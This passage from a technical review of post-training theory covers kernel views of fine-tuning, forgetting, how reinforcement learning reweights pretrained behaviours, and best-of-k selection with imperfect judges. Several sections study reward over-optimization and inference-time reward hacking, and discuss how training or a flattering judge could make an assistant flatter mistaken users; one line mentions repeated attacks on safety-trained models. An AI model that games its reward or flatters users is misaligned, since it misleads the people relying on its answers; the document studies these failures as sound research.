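*f*(*x*; *θ*) ≈ *f*(*x*; *θ*₀) + ∇*f*(*x*; *θ*₀) · (*θ* − *θ*₀)

and the model behaves like a kernel method with the neural tangent kernel from the first section, computed at *θ*₀ instead of at random weights. Researchers can measure this kernel in a real language model. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked whether it describes what fine-tuning does. They extended the theory to Adam and ran experiments on 14 language tasks. Training often followed the kernel when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word, for instance by adding "It was ___" to a film review and comparing the scores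 for "great" and "terrible". A plausible reason is that a pretrained model already half-solves a task in this form, so its weights don't have to move far.

The approach also bears on the question Malladi and colleagues began with, which is why fine-tuning a model with 100 million or more weights on a couple of dozen examples often doesn't overfit badly. In the lazy approximation, gradient descent on 24 examples with one output each can move the weights only along combinations of 24 gradients. What the model learns from the examples depends on the kernel, which pretraining has already shaped.

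Lauditi and colleagues make the same assumption in their formula for lazy fine-tuning, but they calculate the kernel from the source task, so they can predict how a change in pretraining would alter the result. Malladi and colleagues have to measure the kernel anew for each model, but their experiments used real language models.

### Solvable models of forgetting

All of these results concern performance on the new task. Fine-tuning can also damage what the network learned before, and a calculation with two examples shows when. Take a linear model that has learned to answer 1 on an old input *x*, and train it to answer 1 on a new input *x*′ as well. Both inputs have length one and their overlap, *x* · *x*′, is *c*. Before the new training, the model answers *c* on *x*′, so its error is 1 − *c*. Correcting that error changes its answer on the old input by

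*c*(1 − *c*)

This is zero when the inputs share nothing, because the correction doesn't reach the old input, and zero when they are identical, because there is nothing to correct. It peaks at 0.25 when *c* is one half.

Larger models also forget most when tasks are of intermediate similarity. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) shows this with equations for a two-layer student that learns from two teachers in turn, keeping its hidden weights and adding new output weights for the second. Similarity of features and similarity of output weights affect forgetting in different and sometimes asymmetric ways. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) finds the same peak in linear regression, but only when the model has enough spare parameters. When the model has close to the minimum needed to fit the data, forgetting changes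 in only one direction as similarity increases. A fully connected network trained on images with shuffled pixels reproduced both patterns.

Harvard's contribution is *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (2024), by Haozhe Shan and co-authors, which uses an elastic penalty like the one above. Lauditi and colleagues describe this family of theories as dividing the kernel into blocks, one for every pair of tasks. Learning several tasks multiplies each block by a single factor and leaves the pattern inside it unchanged. In a closely related theory of transfer by Ingrosso and co-authors, pretraining has no effect once the network's width is much larger than the size of its datasets. Pretraining still has an effect in Lauditi and colleagues' theory, because their scaling lets features change at any width.

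Rich training may make forgetting worse. Lauditi and colleagues cite experiments by Graldi and co-authors in which richer networks tended to forget more when the tasks changed over time, and average accuracy across tasks was often best at an intermediate level of richness. Lauditi and colleagues' theory could in principle give the loss on the source task after fine-tuning, but they report only the loss on the target task.

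### Which assumptions fit language models

Developers who fine-tune a language model normally keep its output layer, so the model starts from its pretrained answers. This breaks the symmetry between a source task and its opposite. If the linear network kept its pretrained output weights and continued to train only those, the last term in the loss formula would change from *ρ*² to (1 − *ρ*)²:

*L* = (1 − *ν*) [1 − *ρ*² + (1 − *ρ*)²/(1 + *χν*)²]

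With 50 target examples and *γ*₁ = 5, the loss would be 0.18 at a similarity of 0.8 and 0.35 at −0.8. With new output weights, it would be 0.21 in both cases. Pretraining still helps with the reversed task, but the network first has to unlearn its old answers.

Whether fine-tuning is lazy or rich matters more. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that it is nearly lazy, which favours the kernel view and the simpler of Lauditi and colleagues' two settings. But fine-tuning is unlikely to be equally lazy in every case. Even in Malladi and colleagues' experiments, how lazy it was depended on how they phrased the task. Long runs, or tasks very different from anything in pretraining, should change the features more.

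Low-rank fine-tuning saves memory by freezing a weight matrix *W* and training a correction *BA*, the product of two thin matrices. Lauditi and colleagues analyse training of all the weights and leave low-rank methods to future work. The kernel view extends to these methods more easily, and Malladi and colleagues use it to propose an explanation of why they work. In full fine-tuning, a layer contributes (*g* · *g*′)(*u* · *u*′) to the kernel, where *u* is the layer's input and *g* is the gradient at its output. If *B* starts at zero and *A* is random, a low-rank correction replaces *u* · *u*′ with (*Au*) · (*Au*′), which is the same similarity measured through a random projection. For rank *r*, the typical error is about 1/√*r* relative to the lengths of *u* and *u*′. At rank 16, that is 25 per cent in a single layer, and some of the error averages out over many layers. As long as training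 is lazy, low-rank and full fine-tuning should therefore learn similar functions and forget similar things.

In rich training they could differ, because a low-rank correction limits how the features can move. The linear example suggests this limit may be mild for simple tasks. With unlimited data, pretraining changes its input weights along only one direction, and a rank-one correction can represent that change. A task that needs many new features would be harder to capture with a low-rank correction.

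The forgetting models are furthest from practice. They assume two or a few separate tasks whose similarity is known, while a language model's pretraining mixes many tasks that nobody has listed. The basic mechanism still applies, because the kernel still links new examples to old inputs.

### What safety fine-tuning would add

Developers also fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests, to admit uncertainty or to stop flattering users. The network in the solvable theory outputs one number and learns from squared error, but a language model produces a sequence of tokens, each of which affects the probabilities of the next. Its kernel has to relate every possible token in one context to every possible token in another. A small difference in the first few words, such as "I can't" instead of "Sure", can also change the entire rest of the response.

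The training objective is often based on which of two answers a person or another model prefers. The loss is then a function such as log(1 + *e*^(−*m*)), where *m* is the margin by which the trained model's score favours the preferred answer. This loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from about 0.007 at a margin of 5 to 0.00005 at 10, whereas squared error has a target value at which training stops. How far the model moves therefore depends on when the developer stops training or on an added penalty. The elastic penalty is a possible starting point, although it restrains the model's weights rather than its answers. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers also determine what it trains on next.

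The closed formula averages over large random datasets, so it may not describe one set of 100 hand-written refusals well. The underlying equations do apply to small datasets, and Lauditi and colleagues solved them for particular sets of 20 and 50 examples. The formula still suggests why so few examples might be enough. With 100 examples and 10,000 inputs, *ν* is 0.01, and the loss at *γ*₁ = 5 is 0.91 even on an identical task. If pretraining has amplified the feature until *χ* is 400, the loss falls to 0.04. How well a small safety dataset works could therefore depend on whether pretraining has already built a strong feature for the behaviour.

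The theory's largest gap is that it lacks a measure of behaviour outside the target task. Low loss on held-out refusal questions doesn't show whether the model has also begun to refuse harmless medical questions, or whether training on one narrow task has made it worse in general, as in emergent misalignment. The theory already has the formula needed for such a measure, because in lazy fine-tuning the change in the model's output on any input *x* is a weighted sum of kernel values *K*(*x*, *x*_ν) over the fine-tuning examples. A developer would have to compute those values for a broad set of unrelated prompts and relate the resulting sums to behaviour. The forgetting models come closest, since they measure loss on an old task, but an old task has known right answers and a distribution that the researcher chose.

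### Inputs unlike the training data

Unlike most of the earlier results, this theory can connect a model's pretraining to its choice between two rules that fit its fine-tuning data equally well. In the two-number example from the first section, suppose that the source task is "report *x*₁", with the two numbers varying independently and *γ*₁ = 5. The kernel becomes 5.1*x*₁*x*₁′ + *x*₂*x*₂′. After lazy fine-tuning with new output weights on examples where the numbers match, the network answers 4.1/6.1, or 0.67, to the input (1, −1), whereas with lazy pretraining it would answer 0. The source task "report −*x*₁" also leads to 0.67, or to 0.34 if the network keeps its old output weights. For an assistant, this would mean that if pretraining made the user's opinion a strong feature, it could push later fine-tuning towards flattery, even if it had taught the model to contradict users. Lauditi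 and colleagues did not test conflicting rules, but researchers can measure the kernel at the pretrained weights. They could therefore check whether it predicts if a fine-tuned assistant will agree with a mistaken user or correct them.

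## What reinforcement learning does to behaviours learned in pretraining

Fine-tuning on chosen examples shows a model what to answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to each question, the developer supplies only a score for each, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. An answer the model never writes gets no score, so the result depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

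Researchers often can't trace this dependence because they start from models whose pretraining data are secret. Many use Qwen models, whose developers have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code used to train them. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, including Kakade, Pehlevan and Malach, therefore pretrained their own models from scratch on public datasets for *Echo Chamber* (2025).

### Three answer formats in one pretraining mixture

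The models were transformers with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Almost every pretraining mixture contained two collections of mathematical documents, FineMath-3+ and Algebraic-Stack. The researchers also added one or more sets of questions with worked answers, sometimes in several copies.

| Dataset | Questions with answers | Format of the answers | Model that wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
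| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | A Python function with a fixed name | GPT-3.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Code between special tags | Mixtral-8x7B |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary language | Llama 3.1 405B |

A simple text search can tell these formats apart, so the researchers could track how often a model used each one.

The researchers used the training questions of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, for reinforcement learning. A correct final answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, whatever the format. The main algorithm was PPO, which limits how far each update can change the probabilities of the answers. They also tried GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question, and expert iteration, which samples 64 answers per question and fine-tunes the original model on the correct ones. PPO and GRPO also penalized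 the model for moving away from its pretrained behaviour, usually with a strength of 0.001.

### Convergence on one format

A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three datasets came to write almost only TinyGSM-style code during its first pass through the questions, which was also when its accuracy rose fastest. By the end of training, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers had risen by about 5 percentage points. But the answers had become less varied, and pass@64, the share of questions with at least one right answer in 64 attempts, had fallen slightly. Making the penalty ten times as strong preserved some answers in ordinary language and kept pass@64 stable, with similar accuracy on the first attempt (pass@1). Removing the penalty made little difference.

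Models did not always converge on the format that was most common at the start. One small model, pretrained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, began with 62 per cent of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 per cent in the TinyGSM format, but switched to TinyGSM within one pass. With eight copies, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1. It ended up less accurate than the four-copy model, and its accuracy fell further late in training. Training with GRPO also led to the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and accuracy collapsed without recovering. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a failure of the method. In most of their runs, the model converged on the format that had been most accurate after pretraining.

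Model size also affected which format reinforcement learning favoured. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same three datasets converged on ordinary language, although that was its rarest format and its TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start. It finished with higher accuracy than the small model. A developer who used the small model to predict the larger one's format would have been wrong. However, both sizes used the same learning rate, without the μP adjustments described earlier, so the experiment doesn't show whether properly scaled models would converge on the same format.

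Expert iteration shifted the formats only mildly and improved accuracy less than PPO did. For a model pretrained with eight copies of TinyGSM, accuracy was still below 45 per cent after three rounds of expert iteration, while PPO raised it to almost 60 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the shift was slow because every round restarts from the original pretrained model.

Reinforcement learning also changed answers within a format. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM increasingly began its code by copying out the question, and it settled on one style of quotation mark, although neither change was directly rewarded.

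### Gains on harder problems

The researchers then tested the larger models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved on the first attempt.

| Question sets in pretraining | Before reinforcement learning | After training on GSM8K | After training on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8 | 9.6 | not run |
| TinyGSM, four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6 | 12.6 | not run |
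| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4 | 43.6 | 39.8 |
| All three | 33.4 | 43.8 | 39.2 |

Training on easy questions helped more than training on MATH itself, though the researchers did not retune their settings for MATH. The models that gained most had seen synthetic problems resembling MATH in pretraining, so the improvement carried over best to problems that were like those in pretraining but weren't used in reinforcement learning.

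After training on GSM8K, the model pretrained on all three datasets improved its pass@64 from 25 to 38 per cent on the 1983–2024 problems from AIME, a harder American competition. So the loss of variety on GSM8K didn't mean that the model could solve fewer problems everywhere. Older AIME problems may overlap with the MATH data. The size of the gain on the 2022–2024 problems alone is uncertain, because two tables in the paper give different starting values for the same model (0 and 10 per cent).

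### How reward reweights existing answers

Let *π*₀(*y*) be the probability that the pretrained model gives answer *y* to some question, *π*(*y*) the probability after training, and *r*(*y*) the reward. With a penalty of strength *β*, training tries to maximize

Σ *π*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − *β* Σ *π*(*y*) log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the model moves away from its pretrained behaviour. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so *r*(*y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) must be the same for every answer. Therefore

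*π*(*y*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*) *e*^(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

Suppose that one behaviour earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Its probability after training is then:

| Probability before training | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0007% | 2% | 99.8% |

A behaviour stays rare if its starting probability is well below *e*^(−1/*β*), and a behaviour that starts at exactly zero stays at zero. But with the weak penalties that Zhao and colleagues used, this threshold is only about 10⁻⁴³ even at *β* = 0.01, so sampling is the tighter limit. With about 7,500 training questions in GSM8K, eight answers per question and ten passes, the model writes about 600,000 answers. A behaviour with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly never appear among them, so training could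 not reward it.

The formula alone doesn't explain why a model converges on one format, because it multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor. Suppose a model answers some question in format A 62 per cent of the time and in format B 28 per cent of the time, and that 15 per cent of the A answers and 25 per cent of the B answers are right. The ratio of right answers in A to right answers in B is 9.3 to 7, whatever *β* is. If training could instead change only how often the model uses each format across all questions, the average accuracy of a format would act as its reward. With the same accuracies and *β* = 0.01, the model would end up using B about 10,000 times as often as A.

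A real network falls between these two cases. It uses the same weights for every question, so an update that makes a Python function a more likely answer to one question also makes it more likely for others. The network can also get better at answering in a given format. This probably explains the result for the 1-billion-parameter model. Its answers in ordinary language were at first both rarer and less accurate than its code, so they would normally lose in either calculation, but they presumably improved enough during training to overtake the code.

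### Theories of the training process

The formula gives the end point of training but not the path to it, which can be very slow. Suppose three answers to a question have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and starting probabilities of 5, 70 and 25 per cent. The average reward is 0.68. If each answer has its own adjustable score, gradient ascent raises that score in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage over the average. The best answer's score rises by 0.05 × 0.32 = 0.016 and the second-best answer's by 0.70 × 0.22 = 0.154. Because probabilities depend on relative scores, the best answer at first becomes less likely.

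In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call the severe form of this effect coverage collapse. Huang and co-author Kakade are at the Kempner Institute. The paper proves that coverage collapse can happen even if the pretrained model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Basic policy-gradient training can need a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/√*ε* to get within *ε* of the highest possible reward. A KL penalty that always measures distance from the original model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty must be weak for the model to improve much.

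Their remedy is to use a strong penalty and regularly reset the reference to the latest version of the model. If every round reaches its own optimum, the rewards compound:

*π*_*T*(*y*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*) *e*^(*T r*(*y*)/*β*)

after *T* rounds. In the table above, a one-in-a-million behaviour reaches only 2 per cent at *β* = 0.1, but a second round would take it to 99.8 per cent. The limit on rare behaviours therefore depends on keeping the reference fixed. Huang and colleagues note that ProRL, a method for long reinforcement-learning runs, already uses resets because the penalty can otherwise dominate and slow learning.

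Their guarantees on the number of training steps assume that the pretrained features stay frozen and that the reward is a linear function of them. This resembles lazy training and leaves out any new features the model might build. The theory describes how quickly the reward rises, but does not predict which of several formats will become dominant. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) uses the neural tangent kernel to describe how questions are linked, which the reweighting formula does not do. The scaling rules in *CompleteP for RL* address the separate problem of keeping training stable as an agent's network grows.

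### Amplification or creation

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can do more than amplify behaviours learned in pretraining. In an influential 2025 paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yang Yue and co-authors argued that it mostly can't. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), they found that pretrained models catch up with the versions trained with reinforcement learning when both get many attempts at each problem.

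*Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (Qin, Park and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with the Kempner Institute, reports a similar result for individual problems. The team trained three Qwen models with GRPO on MATH and drew 64 answers to each test problem at several levels of randomness. Training helped most on problems the models already solved about 60 per cent of the time, but the trained models solved no test problem that they could not solve before. The models usually chose a sensible plan from the start, and training mainly made them carry it out more reliably. In an artificial task, though, reinforcement learning could overcome this limit if the model could explore new actions and apply them to similar problems.

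The strongest contrary evidence from Harvard is *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* by Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), including Kakade. They applied reinforcement learning to partly pretrained versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 per cent, and also raised pass@32. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that the fine-tuning causes the narrowing, not reinforcement learning itself. This could reconcile their results with those of Zhao and colleagues, whose models had seen millions of solutions to similar questions during pretraining. However, some early runs failed to improve, and the gains on harder MATH problems were weaker.

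*KARL* (2026) trains agents that search for information. It reports that after three rounds of training, its agent did better with two attempts per problem than the original model did with 16, and it presents this as evidence of new abilities.

However, a higher score with a limited number of attempts doesn't establish whether reinforcement learning taught the model to solve new problems. If a model solves a problem in 0.1 per cent of attempts, it has about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 32. Raising the rate to 5 per cent raises that chance to about 81 per cent, although the model could already solve the problem. Repeated failure doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem either, since one that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts has about an 85 per cent chance of failing 16 times in a row.

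*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a new capability as solving a problem that the original agent can't solve in any number of attempts. Taken literally, this would rule out new capabilities on any problem that some piece of text can solve, because a language model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text a nonzero probability. A more useful test is whether the original agent produced the behaviour often enough for it to be found in a realistic number of samples.

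Recent work mostly supports amplification in this practical sense. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) finds that many gains come from finishing an answer before the token limit or getting it right more often, and that trained models rarely solve problems that the original model failed in all eight tries. In a sample of the exceptions, nine of ten new reasoning steps that a human confirmed also appeared in the original model's answers. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved only models that sometimes reached a full solution. Models reached such solutions after extra supervision taught them to combine basic skills, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

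Longer training could still lead to behaviour that the original model would practically never show, because each stage can make the next one easier to reach. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that this happens but attributes it to the whole system, including search, interaction and new information. A harmful behaviour that rises from one in a million answers to one in ten is dangerous even if training amplified it rather than created it.

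### Format as a stand-in for a disposition

*Echo Chamber* comes closer to a study of dispositions than the solvable models, which mostly predict the size of an error. Several formats can earn full reward, and the researchers measured which one the model adopted as a stable habit across many questions. They also knew what the model had seen in pretraining.

But *Echo Chamber* gives no rule for predicting which format wins, and a small change in the mixture or a larger model reversed the outcome. Format is also much easier to measure than honesty. A text search can find a Python function, but judging whether an assistant is honest requires comparing what it says with what it has reason to believe. The reward in these experiments depended only on the right answer, whereas human raters may directly reward flattery. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*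 (2025) studies a closer case. It uses models from cognitive science to track how language models trade off values during reinforcement learning, in open-ended language where answers aren't simply right or wrong.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The gains on MATH-500 show that reinforcement learning affects performance on questions it did not train on, but the researchers measured accuracy there, not whether the model kept its new format. The reweighting formula can't predict whether it would, because it treats each question separately. In the two-number example from the first section, suppose a pretrained model follows "report *x*₁" 70 per cent of the time and "report *x*₂" 30 per cent of the time. Both rules earn full reward when the numbers match, so the formula leaves their shares at 70 and 30, and it gives no prediction for (1, −1), which never earned a reward. A real network might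 come to apply one rule to every input, as the small models did with TinyGSM code. In the same way, an assistant that sometimes flattered users before training could end up flattering them almost always or almost never, even if the reward never distinguished flattery from honesty. *Echo Chamber* makes this a reasonable concern but doesn't test it, because its formats differed in accuracy and so in average reward.

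## Selecting answers with an imperfect judge

Reinforcement learning uses a score to change the model. A developer can also leave the model unchanged, generate several answers to each question and use the score to choose which one the user sees. The score often comes from a second language model, called a judge, or from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. With a perfect judge, more answers could only help. Real judges make mistakes, and a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that the judge overrates. Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, solved a simple model to find out when extra answers help and when they harm.

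### Drawing *k* answers and choosing one

A question in the model is a list *x* of *d* numbers, and the right answer is a weighted sum of them, *μ*_T = *w*_T · *x*/√*d*. The generator, which stands for the language model, learns from *n* noisy examples by Bayesian regression. It starts with a bell curve over possible weights, centred on zero, and updates it on the examples. Its answers to a question then follow a bell curve with mean *m* and variance *s*². The starting curve over the weights pulls *m* slightly towards zero. The variance combines the noise in the training answers with the generator's remaining uncertainty about the weights.

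The judge has its own weights, *w*_R, so it treats *μ*_R = *w*_R · *x*/√*d* as the right answer. Selection works as follows:

1. Draw *k* independent answers from the generator.
2. Give each answer *y* the reward *r*(*y*) = −(*y* − *μ*_R)².
3. Return one of them, with probability proportional to *e*^(*r*(*y*)/*T*).

The temperature *T* controls how strictly selection follows the judge. At *T* = 0, selection always returns the answer with the highest reward, a method called best-of-*k* sampling. At a very high temperature, the choice is almost random. The error is the average squared distance between the returned answer and *μ*_T.

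As *k* grows, the distribution of the returned answer approaches the reweighting formula from the previous section, with the generator as the starting model and *T* in place of the penalty strength. For bell curves, the mean of the returned answer is

(*t* *m* + *μ*_R)/(*t* + 1), where *t* = *T*/(2*s*²)

so the temperature sets a compromise between the generator and the judge. This has an odd consequence, which Halder and Pehlevan also derive for finite *k* at high temperature: the best judge is usually not the most accurate one. If the right answer is 10, the generator averages 9 and *t* is 2, a judge that aims at 12 brings the average to exactly 10. The judge's error cancels the generator's.

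### Accurate and inaccurate judges

With a perfectly accurate judge, *T* = 0 and large *k*, the error is approximately

(*π**s*²/*k*²) exp((*m* − *μ*_T)²/*s*²)

The closest of *k* answers typically lies at a distance proportional to 1/*k* from the truth, and the error is the square of that distance, so doubling the number of answers cuts the error to a quarter. The exponential factor measures how rarely the generator comes close to the truth. If the generator's mean is two standard deviations from the truth, the factor is about 55.

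Other generators can improve more slowly. If the density of answers near the truth is proportional to the *p*-th power of the distance from it, the error falls as *k*^(−2/(1+*p*)), so with *p* = 1 it falls only as 1/*k*. With plenty of training data and an accurate judge, a given percentage increase in *k* helps more than the same increase in training data. The advantage shrinks as the task gets noisier. The comparison doesn't account for the resources each increase requires.

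For an inaccurate judge at *T* = 0, the error approaches (*μ*_R − *μ*_T)² as *k* grows, because selection eventually finds an answer that matches the judge's target almost exactly. To find the best *k* at other temperatures, Halder and Pehlevan expand the error for large *t*. Its first terms are

(*m* − *μ*_T)² + *s*² − (*C*₁/*t*)(1 − 1/*k*) + (*C*₂/*t*²)(1 − 1/*k*)(1 − 2/*k*)

with *C*₁ = *s*² + 2(*m* − *μ*_T)(*m* − *μ*_R) and *C*₂ = *C*₁ + (*m* − *μ*_R)². The *C*₁ term is the benefit of selection, which is positive when higher rewards tend to go with smaller errors. The *C*₂ term is the harm from following the judge too closely, and it grows as the judge's target moves away from the generator's mean. The harm builds up more slowly with *k* than the benefit does, so the error can fall at first and then rise.

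If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are both positive, this happens when *t* is below *t** = 3*C*₂/*C*₁, and the best number of answers is about

*k* = (4/3) *t**/(*t** − *t*)

(The paper also gives a simplified version with 2 in place of 4/3, which doesn't follow from the expansion.) Above *t**, more answers always help. The formula requires *t* to be well above one. For a nearly correct judge, *t** is only about 3, which leaves little or no room for the formula to apply, and in the paper's simulations the error keeps falling as *k* grows. For a fixed *k* above 2, the best temperature is *t* = 2(1 − 2/*k*)*C*₂/*C*₁, which is higher when the judge is worse.

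### An illustration with a judge that is off by 1.5

The numbers below illustrate the second regime and do not come from the paper. The generator's answers follow a standard bell curve centred on the right answer, so *m* = *μ*_T = 0 and *s* = 1. One judge is accurate, and the other gives its highest score to an answer of 1.5. The temperature is zero.

| Answers drawn, *k* | Error with the accurate judge | Error with the judge that is off by 1.5 |
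|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 2.24 |

The inaccurate judge helps slightly in choosing between two answers, because it can reject one that is far too low. With three or more, the developer would do better to ignore it. As the number of answers grows, the error approaches 1.5², or 2.25.

A higher temperature limits the damage. With unlimited answers, the error is 2.25/(1 + *t*)² + *t*/(1 + *t*), which is lowest at *t* = 3.5, where it equals 0.89. The high-temperature formulas are only rough here. They give a best *t* of 6.5 instead of 3.5, and a *t** of 9.75, while a direct calculation gives about 5.1.

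### Experiments with language models

Halder and Pehlevan looked for the same patterns in six language models that answered GSM8K questions. One judge was Mistral-7B, a general language model that they prompted to score each solution from 0 to 10. The other was a Qwen model trained to check mathematical solutions step by step. Selecting answers with the Qwen judge raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 77 to 87 per cent, while the Mistral judge raised it by only about 1 per cent.

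With the Qwen judge at *T* = 0, the error fell almost steadily as *k* grew, roughly as a power law. With the Mistral judge, the error was lowest at a finite *k* and a particular temperature. A more detailed judging prompt lowered the best temperature and left the best *k* about the same, as the solvable model suggests will happen when the judge improves moderately.

These experiments support the shape of the predictions but not their numerical values, and Halder and Pehlevan call them qualitative. The exponent for the Qwen judge was not 2, and they account for this by fitting *p* to the curve afterwards. The two settings also define error differently, since a GSM8K answer is either right or wrong. One solution in the appendix contains the line 9 × 2 = 20 but ends with the correct answer, 18. The Mistral judge gave it 0 with the short prompt and 5 with the detailed one, although it counted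 as fully correct in the experiment. Some of a judge's apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable penalties for errors in the working.

### Over-optimization of trained reward models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the rise and fall before this model existed. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), fitted formulas to it, using a "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the truth. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label data for reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Its scaling law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. Such studies can't detect the gold model's mistakes.

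In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They drew up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and selected the one that an open reward model scored highest. They also tested a remedy called caution. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtracted the network's error from the reward. This error tends to be large on unusual answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

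| Test | Reward model, best result for any number of answers | Reward model, 512 answers | Reward model with caution, 512 answers | Caution alone, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On the two harder tests, choosing the most typical answer worked better than any method that used the reward model. In one GSM8K example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the solution probably dropped because it didn't follow the required format, so caution may detect unusual presentation more than faulty reasoning.

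The judge in the solvable model has the wrong target for a question from the start, whereas Yu and colleagues describe a reward model that is reliable on typical answers and fails on the unusual ones that a large pool contains. Both failures make accuracy rise and then fall, so a developer can't tell them apart from the curve alone. A penalty on unusual answers can help with either. In the illustration, subtracting 2*y*² from the reward moves the judge's target from 1.5 to 0.5 and lowers the limiting error from 2.25 to 0.25. But this works because the generator is right on average. If the generator were biased, the same penalty could keep the selected answers close to its mistake.

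*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), also from Harvard, recommends adjusting the temperature. In one test, the proxy reward disagreed with the true reward only on the top 5 per cent of answers. With about 50 answers or more, a tuned temperature gave a true reward about 10 per cent higher than best-of-*k*. Tuning requires some true scores, which a developer may have to buy from people or from a much larger model.

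They also state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction as *k* grows or changes direction exactly once. The theorem doesn't hold that generally. Suppose the only good answers are between the 80th and 90th percentiles of the judge's scores or in the top 0.01 per cent. The chance of selecting a good answer is 10 per cent with one draw, rises to 27 per cent with six, falls to 1 per cent with 50 and rises again to 63 per cent with 10,000. A developer who has seen one peak therefore can't assume that there are no others.

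For questions with right and wrong answers, the outcome depends on whether right or wrong answers get the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that selection can keep improving even when extreme scores are common, as long as most of the answers with those scores are correct.

### What the model adds and leaves out

The measurements had already shown that too much selection can hurt. The solvable model predicts when the harm starts, given the generator's mean and spread, the judge's target and the temperature. It also separates the effect of a better judge from that of a better generator, which is hard to do with real models. Applying the formulas to a language model would require knowing how far the judge's target is from the truth, and a developer who knew that could simply correct the judge.

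The generator never changes in this model, but training it against its judge would move its mean and spread towards the judge's target. In the illustration, one round of training at *t* = 3.5 would give an error of 0.89, but ten rounds, each starting from the last result, would give about 1.5. Gao and co-authors found that reinforcement learning moved further from the original model than best-of-*k* did before over-optimizing to the same degree, but that the relation between proxy and gold scores was similar for both. A theory of selection may therefore describe some of what happens in training, though not the new answers a trained generator could learn to produce.

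The model also assumes that answers are independent single numbers, each with one correct value. Halder and Pehlevan only sketch extensions to majority voting and beam search, which discards weak candidates before the final choice. The Pehlevan Group has also modelled how the success of attacks on safety-trained models grows with repeated attempts.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The error formula applies to each input separately, so it also covers off-distribution inputs if the judge's target there is known. In the two-number example from the first section, suppose the generator's answers to (1, −1) average 0 and the judge has learned "report *x*₁". With many answers, the average output is 1/(1 + *t*), which approaches 1 as the temperature falls. A judge that had learned "report *x*₂" would push the output towards −1, although both judges are perfect whenever the numbers match. Selection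 therefore moves the system's output towards the judge's rule, but the theory doesn't predict which rule the judge will learn. If a developer tuned *k* on questions where the user is right, a flattering judge would look accurate and a large *k* would look best. When a user was mistaken, the same large *k* would make the assistant's answer more flattering than a single draw.

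## Which rule a network learns when its data allow several

Researchers can use grammar to study, under controlled conditions, a choice like the one between honesty and flattery. They write training sentences that two rules handle equally well, then test the model on sentences where the rules disagree. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) did this with small transformers, varying the training data to see which rule the models would adopt.

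### Two rules for forming a question

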